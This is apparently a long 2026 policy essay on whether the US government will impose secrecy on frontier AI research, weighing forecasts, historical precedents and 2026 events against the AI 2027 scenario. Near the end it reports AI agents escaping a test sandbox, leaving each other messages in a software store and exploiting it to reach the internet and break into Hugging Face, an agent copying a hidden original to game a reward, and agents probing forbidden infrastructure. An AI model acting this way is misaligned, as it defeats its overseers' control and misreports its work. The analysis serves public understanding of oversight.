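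OpenAI announced that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, its September model. Everything else went on general sale, and OpenAI's help pages list a version of Astra in several paid ChatGPT plans. It isn't clear whether officials asked for the limit on hacking abilities, so the announcement doesn't prove that OpenAI acted alone.

### What stayed open

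Companies kept releasing their strongest products through the autumn. On 19 November, Zvi's *AI #195* listed Claude Fable 5.2, two versions of GPT-6.2 and two new Google models among the latest releases. He noted that the larger GPT-6.2 version matched Fable on one broad capability index and was slightly behind on another.

These releases are consistent with *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain also sells new models until the end of 2026, but they fit AI Futures Project's later, more competitive scenario better. They don't let the public see the models that do the research, such as the three unreleased ones behind Anthropic's recent speed-up.

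Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public on 19 November, according to Zvi. Companies with public shareholders must disclose important facts and risks to them. Anthropic's 10 November filing about its research threshold was an early example. This duty gives companies a legal reason to reveal things that a secretive government might want kept quiet. Neither *AI 2027* nor Aschenbrenner says much about investors.

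British testers still had access to unreleased American models in 2026. In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5, the UK's AI Security Institute, the US government and several private groups helped test its safeguards. Anthropic says they spent thousands of hours on this in total. But Fable 5 was about to be released, so these tests don't show whether the institute could examine a model that Anthropic kept internal, which is the kind it loses access to in *AI 2027*.

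The June order also showed a faster way for Britain to lose access than the one in the scenario, where OpenBrain relies on a gap in its agreement. As written, the order applied to every foreign national in the world, which would include the institute's British staff. A US official could exclude the institute with a single letter.

### New bodies in Washington

On 29 September, after several companies' AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems, President Trump announced that leading AI firms had signed a White House accord. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and leaves most of the supervision to the companies.

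Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI), chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary as members.

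The choice of an intelligence chief looks like a step towards secrecy, and some critics see it that way. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, says the administration is treating the safety of AI models as a security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. But the Force also includes the country's main consumer protection regulator, and Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

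The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force agreed to commission a study of AI's risks from the president's science advisers and didn't discuss new laws or rules. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

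Its leaders have also told AI companies that they won't tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and other problems. This would give officials more information about private AI research, but how much they would share with the public is uncertain. If companies start treating confidential reports as a substitute for public ones, outsiders could end up knowing less.

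On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own. The National Law Review explains that a memo of 13 October gave it six tasks:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI
- prevent its offices' investigations and cases from conflicting
- recommend which offences to pursue first
- serve as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force
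- take over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinate the department's own lawsuits
- write guidance for prosecutors and advise on new laws.

The memo mainly addresses misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It doesn't give the department any new power to stop a company from publishing its research. The task force includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, so it could help officials catch spies or leakers, as the government does at OpenBrain in 2027. However, none of the six tasks mentions leaks.

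### The government's own testers go quiet

The clearest loss of public information in 2026 came when CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking why in August. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 8 November 2026).

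Either political control or neglect could explain the silence. CAISI has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of its parent institute has also been acting as its director. With so little money and so much turnover, the centre might publish little even if no one had told it to stop. The White House didn't answer Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

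Some people think working closely with the White House could bring CAISSI more money and influence. But a testing centre under the president's staff is less independent, and critics fear officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry.

The centre still does some testing. In June its researchers tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5. The public learned from Anthropic that the researchers had found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", a verdict the company had good reason to publicise. If the centre doesn't publish its own results, people may hear mostly about the tests that companies pass.

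The order Trump signed on 2 June adds formal secrecy. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are dangerous enough to become "covered frontier models". Officials may share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much new machinery it creates.

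The order also has the gap that causes Britain to lose its access in *AI 2027*. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. If it plans to keep the model for its own research, that period never begins. The order does let a developer ask officials to assess a model still under development, but doesn't require it to.

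In *AI 2027*, the company is the first to stop informing the public, and the state later adds its own restrictions. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI kept publishing system cards, though Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. The government's testing centre, however, stopped informing the public, and its new benchmarks were classified from the start.

### Congress after the midterms

The midterm elections in November may reverse some of this. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that voters elected Democratic majorities, and expects them to investigate what technology companies have been doing for the past two years. When the new majorities take office in January 2027, they can choose the committee chairs, who can usually issue subpoenas and could demand CAISSI's unpublished results and call its former directors as witnesses.

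This is still only an expectation. The administration could delay its answers or claim the material is classified. But in *AI 2027*, Congress starts to investigate only after a whistleblower's leak in October 2027. A hostile majority starting nine months earlier would make it much harder for an administration to build a project in secret. It could also make officials more careful about what they write down or publish.

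### Prediction by prediction

The dates in the table are those in the scenarios, without any adjustment for slower progress.

| Predicted step | What had happened by late 2026 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company uses its best model internally before releasing it (*AI 2027*, late 2025) | Three unreleased models sped up research at Anthropic | Match |
| One company leads its American rivals by three to nine months (*AI 2027*, 2026) | OpenAI said it matched Mythos Preview in under three months | Mismatch, judging by known models |
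| The Pentagon quietly hires the leading developer (*AI 2027*, late 2026) | Anthropic signed a contract in July 2025, then fell out with the Pentagon in public | Match, but early and not quiet |
| Officials become alarmed about AI (Aschenbrenner, 2026 or 2027) | They restricted two companies' models and set up two task forces, but planned no new rules | Partial match |
| A company withholds its best model as too dangerous (*AI 2027*, January 2027) | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but published its abilities | Not yet due, partial match |
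| Officials tighten a company's security through its defence contract (*AI 2027*, February 2027) | The Commerce Department used export controls instead | Not yet due |
| Some foreign employees lose access (*AI 2027*, May 2027) | An order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two models for 18 days | Not yet due, brief match |
| Britain's testers lose access (*AI 2027*, by May 2027) | They tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release | Not yet due, no lasting loss |
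| Executives and officials run the leading company together (*AI 2027*, October 2027) | The Force's named members are all officials, and it doesn't direct research | Not yet due |
| The government merges the developers or starts its own project (Aschenbrenner, 2027 or 2028; *AI 2027*, November 2027) | The companies were still competing | Not yet due |

Nearly all the steps that came early limited who could use a model. Officials made much less effort to control what people could know about one. Anthropic was free to publish the June order, criticise it and describe the flaw that had caused it, and OpenAI could complain publicly about the request it had accepted. A government intent on secrecy would have tried to prevent that. Officials seem to have worried mainly that hackers would use the models, and keeping the models' existence secret would have done little to prevent that.

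In *AI 2027* the government works through a defence contract, whereas in 2026 the Commerce Department and the White House imposed most of the restrictions. Contracts are still the easier way to keep research secret, but the Fable 5 order showed that officials can halt a release in one afternoon without the developer's consent.

### Which degree of state involvement?

For most of 2026, the leading companies were at the second degree on the five-degree scale. They briefed officials about new models but decided for themselves what to sell and publish. The Fable 5 order put Anthropic at the third degree for 18 days, because the company couldn't lift the restriction itself. OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-5.6 was between the second and third degrees, because OpenAI let officials approve its customers but could legally have ignored the request.

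Since July the companies have been back at the second degree, though Anthropic is closer to the third than it was in the spring. It can sell Fable 5 only as long as the Commerce Department chooses not to restore the controls. There is no public evidence that any company has reached the fourth degree, at which officials would share control of its research, or the fifth.

Public evidence is least reliable for the third degree, because a secrecy clause in a government contract could be secret too. One or more companies may already have accepted such terms for some of their work. A merger would be far harder to hide, since customers and investors would notice if several rival companies stopped competing.

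## How likely is it that a government would impose such secrecy?

Secrecy on the scale described in *AI 2027* requires three things. AI systems have to take over most AI research, the US government has to direct that research, and the government's direction has to leave outsiders knowing less than they otherwise would. The third doesn't follow from the second, because a government can force companies to disclose what they are doing. Forecasters have published estimates for the first two, but apparently not for the third.

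### When will AI do most of the research?

The fast forecasts for an intelligence explosion point to 2027 or 2028. In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithmic progress ten times faster by June 2027, 26 months after the scenario came out. If events run at 75% of the scenario's pace, as the *AI 2027* team later judged, that happens in early 2028, and at 65% it happens in August 2028. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028.

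The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from spring 2026, reports much later dates. The median AI expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median superforecaster, meaning someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, expected it in 2047.

Different definitions explain part of this gap. The Institute's panel had to imagine AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could do nearly all of Anthropic's research and still be worse than a good tax lawyer at tax law. But definitions can't explain a gap of 20 years. If an AI could build its own successor unaided in 2028, it would be surprising if later systems took until 2050 to master tax law.

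Both sides acknowledge errors. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Older surveys appear to have been even further off. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) cited one in which AI researchers gave even odds of automating work like their own by 2060. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing almost half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Short tasks are the easy part, so this doesn't show that Clark is right, but 2060 now looks like a very late estimate for automating AI research.

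### What forecasters expect the state to do

The most thorough forecast of a state role is *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. It describes a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, some of whom had worked for the Defense Department or the CIA. They considered the first AI system that lets researchers do ten weeks' work on algorithms in one week. Assuming an American developer builds it by the end of 2035, their average estimate of the chance that the US government leads the project was 34%, with the forecasters averaging 28% and the policy experts 40%.

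To count as leading, the government must decide when training starts and stops, and acquire the finished model to use as it likes. The participants thought it would most likely do this through a consortium of several developers (14%) or a contract with one (9%). They gave 4% each to a government laboratory and to nationalising a company midway through the work, and 3% to legally compelling a company to build the system.

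The events of *AI 2027* wouldn't count, because OpenBrain reaches a tenfold speed-up in June 2027 but officials don't get a share of its decisions until October. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire such a system after someone had built it, which wouldn't count either. The 34% is therefore probably too low an estimate of the chance that the state will ever direct this kind of research.

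The likelihood is also very uncertain. On average, the participants' 90% ranges ran from 11% to 61%, and talking to one another hardly changed their minds.

The questions on prediction sites are looser. In November 2025, 82 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave a 20% chance of this happening before 2029. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the chance for *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* before 2030 was 21% in February 2026, down from 37% in November 2024. "Control" in the Manifold question could mean that officials consistently pressure OpenAI's chief executive into major decisions, or that they shut the company down.

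The highest estimate comes from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money. According to Octagon AI, Kalshi's price in June 2026 implied a 40% chance that the government would take operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030. But traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, each worth at most a dollar, so one person with a few hundred dollars could have moved the price.

| Source | What the government would do | Deadline | Chance |
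| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* | Lead the project that first speeds up AI research tenfold | 2035, if a US developer gets there by then | 34% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Take control of any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | 20% |
| Manifold, February 2026 | Take control of OpenAI or its major technologies | Before 2030 | 21% |
| Kalshi, June 2026 | Take operational control of any private AI company or project | Before 2030 | 40% |

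Most of these figures are older than the June order that took Anthropic's models off the market, so forecasters might give higher ones today.

Historical rates fall in a similar range. *Will the US government control the first AGI?* looks at about 27 important technologies since the 1880s and finds that the US government controlled the development of 28% of them. The share was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% in peacetime. It was 38% for the most expensive technologies, but that is three cases out of eight, and one fewer government-controlled case would have lowered it to 25%.

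The result also depends heavily on which technologies seem comparable to AI. The workshop's organisers counted state-led projects in five groups and found that states led 78% of megaprojects but only 23% of past advances in AI. Someone who compares the next model to the Apollo programme is therefore more likely to expect the state to lead than someone who compares it to ChatGPT.

### Theft, weapons and China

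The risk of theft is a good argument for some state role. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a report by RAND, a US think tank, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. But a government can help without taking control. An intelligence agency can guard a company's data centre while the company goes on publishing what its models can do and how they fail. Preventing theft requires keeping the weights and training methods secret, and officials would extend that secrecy to safety tests only if they wanted more than theft prevention requires.

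Dangerous capabilities are more likely to provoke a sudden intervention. Officials restricted two companies' models in June 2026 because of hacking, and a disaster could lead them to go much further. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The panel gave even odds that such an event, if it occurs, comes by 2035. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 31% chance of such an event by 2035.

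Faster AI research is less frightening than a new weapon. A president would more easily grasp the danger of a model that helps a novice make a pathogen than of one that shortens experiments on training methods. One workshop participant thought officials might not find a tenfold speed-up "attention-grabbing" and would focus on later milestones. This weakens scenarios in which Washington steps in because of the intelligence explosion. The government might instead take control because of a weapon and only then learn how much of the research was automated.

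A narrow lead over China could make the US government either more or less likely to intervene. Five of the eleven workshop participants thought Washington would be more likely to compel a company if an adversary developed very advanced capabilities. But reorganising an industry takes time. If the American lead is two months, as it is for much of *AI 2027*, and a merger causes three months of confusion, the United States would lose its lead. With a comfortable lead, there is less reason to merge. *Soft Nationalization* quotes an older estimate by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that Chinese models were 18 months behind. The argument for a merger is strongest if American officials think they have already fallen behind, because they then have less to lose from disruption.

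Much therefore depends on what officials believe. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the decision to nationalize will depend on each government's perception of risk and on leaps in AI development, both of which are hard to forecast.

### What stands in the way

Money is one obstacle. *Soft Nationalization* considers a takeover in the style of the Manhattan Project unrealistic because AI development involves more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of people. It expects government control to increase gradually instead. The Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion, about 0.3% of US economic output from 1943 to 1945. The same share of three years' output today would be around $270 billion, assuming annual output of $30 trillion. Congress could find that much in an emergency, but that sum would not replace what private investors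 provide.

Investors also expect the companies to sell products. A government that kept the best models secret would cut off their revenue and have to replace it or accept slower progress. One workshop participant pointed out that a consortium might avoid part of this problem, because it may need coordination more than public money. That is less true of a secret consortium than of one whose members keep selling their products.

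State control is also harder because the leading companies are so similar. Four workshop participants thought the government wouldn't want to pick a winner, and saw this as a reason for a consortium. Two others doubted that rivals could work together effectively. If both points are right, officials would avoid the simpler option of backing one company, and a consortium might fail.

Resistance from staff is harder to judge. According to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the industry to slow down. Employees who organise like that could also resign from a secret military project. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. They might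 welcome an order to withhold those models, at least if it also barred the company from using them. Staff also have less leverage from threatening to resign as AI takes over more of their work.

The effect of public distrust is similarly ambiguous. A Townhall opinion piece cites a September poll in which most respondents, including most Trump voters, wanted an immediate halt to superintelligence development, and another in which 63% believed the technology could destroy humanity. It doesn't say who ran the polls. If the numbers are about right, many voters would support taking the technology away from the companies. But they would probably not support a government that secretly went on building it, and a leak would badly damage the officials in charge.

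Most technologies that armies depend on were not developed in a secret government program like the Manhattan Project. The military needs electricity, steel and computing, but the government has mostly bought them from private companies. It keeps the final military designs secret, such as the blueprints of a bomber or a submarine, and leaves the supporting industries open. If AI is a general input like electricity, the Pentagon can buy ordinary models, add its own secret data and tools, and classify only the result.

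How well the comparison with electricity works for AI depends on how much has to be added to a model before it is dangerous. Nobody can bomb a city with electricity alone, but Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws without any secret military additions. For hacking at least, the general model was already close to being the weapon. The comparison works better for missiles or logistics. Aschenbrenner could also reply that electricity had no equivalent of model weights, which a company spends billions to produce and a spy can copy in an afternoon.

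### The bomb and the codes

The Manhattan Project is the usual precedent for state secrecy over dangerous research. The secrecy began before the project, in 1940, when American physicists agreed among themselves to hold back papers on nuclear fission for fear of helping Germany. The Army took over in 1942 and moved the work to fenced sites. One drawback of the secrecy was that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the Americans had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be building a bomb.

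This resembles the first steps in *AI 2027*, where the developer becomes secretive before the state requires it. But Mint calls the atomic bomb project and AI development polar opposites, because the US government started the bomb project, oversaw all of it, and understood the science it was paying for. It did not have to take the bomb from shareholders or explain to millions of customers why a product had been withdrawn.

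The government was much less successful with research it hadn't started. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had a near-monopoly on serious cryptography in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later three researchers at MIT devised the RSA encryption method, and *Scientific American* offered its readers copies of their paper by post.

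In July 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' professional association that presenting cryptography research at an international conference could break arms export laws. Stanford's lawyers worried they might not be able to protect students, so Professor Martin Hellman presented two students' papers himself. Nobody was prosecuted. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. It lifted the order within months, after he and his university protested publicly. By 1981 the NSA had settled for asking academics to submit their papers voluntarily for review before publication.

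The agency failed for reasons that partly apply to AI. The researchers worked outside the government, wanted to publish and had the support of universities. Cryptography also needed little more than mathematics and ordinary computers, so anyone could continue the work. British intelligence had discovered the same methods a few years earlier and kept them secret for more than 20 years, until 1997, but this achieved very little because academics found the methods independently.

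The government did better at controlling products. Until about 2000, long after the mathematics was public, export rules kept strong encryption out of much of the software American companies sold abroad. The June 2026 order similarly restricted who could use a model rather than what people could say about it.

AI research in 2026 has features of both cases. Private researchers developed the technology before the government did and built a business on it, as happened with cryptography. But the work also needs scarce equipment on a vast scale, as the bomb did, and only a few organisations have enough chips and power. Officials who wanted control would therefore need to deal with a handful of companies rather than mathematics departments across the country. Those companies are also less eager to publish than the academic cryptographers were, since they already keep their best methods from competitors.

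In late November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades, as Ya Libnan reports. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but alarmed cryptographers set up an emergency review group. Anthropic announced the result publicly, whereas the government's codebreakers in 1977 would have wanted to keep such a result to themselves.

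In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) thinks nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She notes that senior officials make them, including Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She does accept one parallel, that the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that may harm millions, just as a president can decide alone to launch nuclear weapons.

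A nuclear weapon does harm when a president orders its use, but a released model does harm later, when strangers misuse it. Gibbons quotes two other experts who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. The risk of misuse after release gives officials a strong reason to control releases, but much less reason to hide a model's existence, which is the feature of the Manhattan Project used in the scenarios.

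### Would outsiders see less?

A larger state role doesn't always mean more secrecy. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* draws a comparison with car testing, in which the US government crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. State involvement therefore gives buyers more information about cars.

Some of the companies are asking for something similar. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators embedded in the companies, along with a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also wants the government to be able to block training and releases. A state with these powers would direct AI research to some extent, but outsiders could still learn more than they do now. Even nationalisation could let outsiders learn more. Schneier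 on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail commercially.

Congress has so far passed none of this. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because start-ups, unlike large companies, couldn't afford to comply with the rules.

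The administration's actions in 2026 mostly reduced visibility. It finished a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models by its 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Two days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret safety measures that officials were preparing with the companies, while lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The Commerce Department's testing centre had already stopped publishing. All three arrangements were voluntary or informal, so this administration seems to be habitually secretive even when the stakes are fairly low.

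The likelihood of secrecy probably depends a great deal on which agency is in charge. The workshop participants thought there was a 34% chance that the government would lead the first project to speed up AI research tenfold and, if it did, a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project. Together, these estimates give about a 16% chance of a project run by the security services. Four participants reasoned that national security would be the main motive for starting a project, so a security agency would be the natural choice to run it. Another thought that the Defense Department might drive away the foreign researchers the project needed.

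A release ban is a smaller step, and forecasters consider it more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance by 2028, and 50% by 2030, that the United States, Britain or the European Union restricts the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The June order didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic's models were already on sale. Such a ban would prevent customers from testing the model, but the developer could still publish its own results, and evaluators could still examine the model.

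The chance that outsiders would see less seems well above one half if a security agency ran the research, but it could easily be below one half if a civilian regulator supervised private companies under a published law.

### Multiplying the answers

Suppose two people estimate the chance that all three events happen by 2030. The inputs are invented only to show how the disagreement works. Each percentage assumes that the events in the rows above it have happened.

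| Event | Person who expects secrecy | Person who doubts it | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI does most AI research | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| The government directs that research | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Outsiders see less as a result | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |
| All three | 21% | 1% | 21 |

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the timeline. If the doubter accepted only the other person's figure for AI research, the doubter's total would rise from 1% to 6%. Accepting only the figure for the government's role instead would raise it to 2.5%, and accepting only the figure for visibility would raise it to 1.4%. Even if both people used the workshop's 34% for the government's role, their totals would be 14% and 1.7%, which still differ by a factor of more than eight.

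If the deadline were extended to 2060 and both gave AI a 90% chance of doing most of the research by then, their totals would be about 32% and 9%. The remaining difference would come entirely from their disagreement about how governments would behave.

The probabilities in the rows also depend on one another. Four workshop participants thought that very fast progress makes a state-led project less likely, because the government moves too slowly to organise one in time. Someone who raises the first number should perhaps lower the second. The table also leaves out secrecy imposed before AI does most of the research, for example after a theft or a biological attack, so the total chance of state-directed secrecy is higher than either product.

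### Do such forecasts make secrecy more likely?

Critics argue that predictions of a secret government project help to create one. If officials read that superintelligence is three years away and will determine who dominates the world, drastic measures start to look reasonable. Kannegieter warned in 2024 that with so short a deadline, national security officials "can justify nearly anything", including nationalising companies, excluding foreign researchers and banning some large models. The workshop's organisers also worry that confident claims of an imminent American project could lead other countries to start their own, which Washington would then cite to justify its project.

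Kannegieter's technical case against AGI by 2027 now looks weak. He wrote that language models can't reason, but according to Townhall, models from OpenAI and Anthropic have since resolved hundreds of open mathematical problems. His warning about deadlines doesn't depend on that case and, if anything, matters more when the deadline is plausible.

There is some evidence that these scenarios have been influential. A commission advising Congress called for a Manhattan-style programme five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, and the vice president has read *AI 2027*. On Manifold, the estimated chance that the government takes control of OpenAI rose by 15 percentage points when the essay came out. The rise may only mean that traders found the arguments convincing, and the estimate fell by about as much between November 2024 and February 2026.

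The evidence that forecasts caused anything the government did in 2026 is weaker. Fears about hacking drove most of the restrictions, and officials would have had those fears even if nobody had written a scenario. A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts, and *AI 2027* opposes much of what its story describes. If people who dislike state secrecy stopped writing about it, they would have fewer safeguards ready when officials proposed it.

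Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable discourages people from trying to stop it. The workshop put the probability at 34% and recommended preparing for both public and private development, which leaves readers a reason to try to change the outcome.

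## What would outsiders no longer be able to check?

Outsiders lose much of their evidence about an AI model as soon as its developer decides not to release it, even without government involvement. State-directed secrecy then closes off sources that a company can only discourage, such as employees who talk to reporters. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and the victim publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. That incident is the best evidence so far of what outside scrutiny adds and how much it already depends on a developer's consent.

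### What a company can withhold and what a state can forbid

| Channel | If the company keeps the model to itself | If the state adds secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | Nobody outside uses the model | Officials can also block a later release |
| Third-party evaluators | They see what the company lets them see | They need clearances and can't publish |
| Public testing institutes | They get access only if the company agrees | The national institute may see more but publish less, and foreign institutes lose access |
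| Publication | The company decides what to leave out | Staff need official permission, even for safety findings |
| The press | Reporters need employees who will talk | Those employees risk prosecution |
| Legislatures | They can summon executives, if they know what to ask | Members who hear the answers can't repeat them in public |
| Whistleblowers | They risk their jobs and a lawsuit | They can lawfully tell only people with clearances |

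A company's own secrecy does the most damage in the first row, because academics and customers can no longer experiment on the model without permission. Stix and colleagues argue that outsiders can't confidently work out an internal model's uses and risks from public evidence. In 2025 they had no public evidence on whether companies ran such models with incomplete safeguards.

A state adds more secrecy in the last three rows of the table. An employee who tells a newspaper about a danger at a private company may be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement but usually commits no crime. Once officials classify the same facts, telling the newspaper is a crime. The employee can still lawfully go to an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress. By the time the memo about Agent-4 leaks in *AI 2027*, leaking it would probably be illegal.

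Nationality and clearance rules also exclude people with rare skills. An order that bars foreigners, for example, would exclude Britain's AI Security Institute, which is much better funded than CAISI, its US counterpart. Academics without clearances could still study older public models, but they couldn't read even a redacted account of the newest one.

### How a fault can reach the next model

Wide use matters for alignment because some faults appear only in rare situations. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 long tasks. A company that tests it on 10,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of seeing the fault, while customers who run a million tasks would see it about ten times.

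During an intelligence explosion, the company would also run so many tasks that rare faults would still occur, but someone would have to notice them. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, and people need several days to check what the model does in one day. Customers who lose money or data have a strong reason to complain, while a researcher whose experiment has just succeeded has less reason to ask how.

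A fault in an ordinary product does harm until the company fixes it, but a fault in a model that helps build its successor may also affect the next model, for example through training data the first model writes or tests it designs. Stix and colleagues worry most about "scheming" AI, which covertly pursues its own goals. A company that unknowingly used such a system to automate its research, or to replace its safety researchers, would give it access and resources without knowing what it was doing with them.

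The successor can also be misaligned even if the older model has no hidden plan. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 tries to align Agent-4 but can't reliably tell real success from apparent success, and OpenBrain's managers are unwilling to give up performance for safety. Outsiders can't test even Agent-3's smaller public version until Agent-3 has been doing research for four months.

OpenAI's 2026 investigation found cases where training strengthened unwanted behaviour and nobody stopped it. In one case from its technical report on the July break-in, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it read the hidden original and copied it exactly. The training system rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. Probing of forbidden infrastructure also became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack. OpenAI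 measured this only afterwards, when it reviewed the model's written reasoning.

OpenAI later stopped training the models derived from that one. It hasn't published evidence that any of them inherited the fault. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, but it might still have influenced products, for instance by generating training data for them. That question was outside the agreed scope of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

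Releasing a model doesn't expose every fault either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part in the attack. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test. Customers use the model with those safeguards on, so they might never have seen it behave this way.

### How far behind would outsiders fall?

The progress multipliers in *AI 2027* give a rough measure of how much research a period of secrecy hides. The scenario doesn't give one for every month, so the table carries each figure forward until the next one. "Ordinary" progress is what human researchers would have achieved without AI help. The last column also counts computing power, which accounts for half of ordinary progress.

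| Period | Multiplier in each month | Ordinary algorithmic progress | Ordinary overall progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to June 2027 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10 | 28 months | 17 months |
| July to September 2027 | 10, 25, 50 | 85 months | 44 months |
| Any six months at 1.9 | 1.9 throughout | 11.4 months | 8.7 months |

An outsider might know everything about OpenBrain's algorithms on 1 January 2027 but learn nothing after that. If they assumed that research continued at its old pace, by the end of June they would underestimate OpenBrain's progress by 22 months. In July, rival companies release models close to what OpenBrain had in January, so anyone who judged the state of AI from those products would make much the same mistake.

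In July 2027, OpenBrain narrows the gap between its public and internal models by releasing Agent-3-mini. But in August and September, it makes another 75 months' worth of algorithmic progress at the ordinary pace, and the public doesn't hear of Agent-4 until October. The later progress figures are the least reliable, because *AI 2027* predicts that OpenBrain will soon approach the limits of Agent-4's design.

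The third row is closer to the situation in 2026. Anthropic's September system card implies a multiplier below 2, close to METR's later estimate of 1.9. At that rate, six months of secrecy hide less than 12 months of ordinary progress. Six months is also a normal delay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, guesses in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists.

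A higher multiplier also makes careful outside reviews go out of date faster. METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks. In that time, a company with a multiplier of 1.9 makes about five months of ordinary algorithmic progress. A company with a multiplier of 50 would make more than ten years' worth, and the evaluators would be describing a model it had long since replaced.

### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face?

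In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and some were probably impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. They found they could leave messages for one another there, and then used flaws in the store to reach the internet.

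OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The main dates, taken from the company's own account, are:

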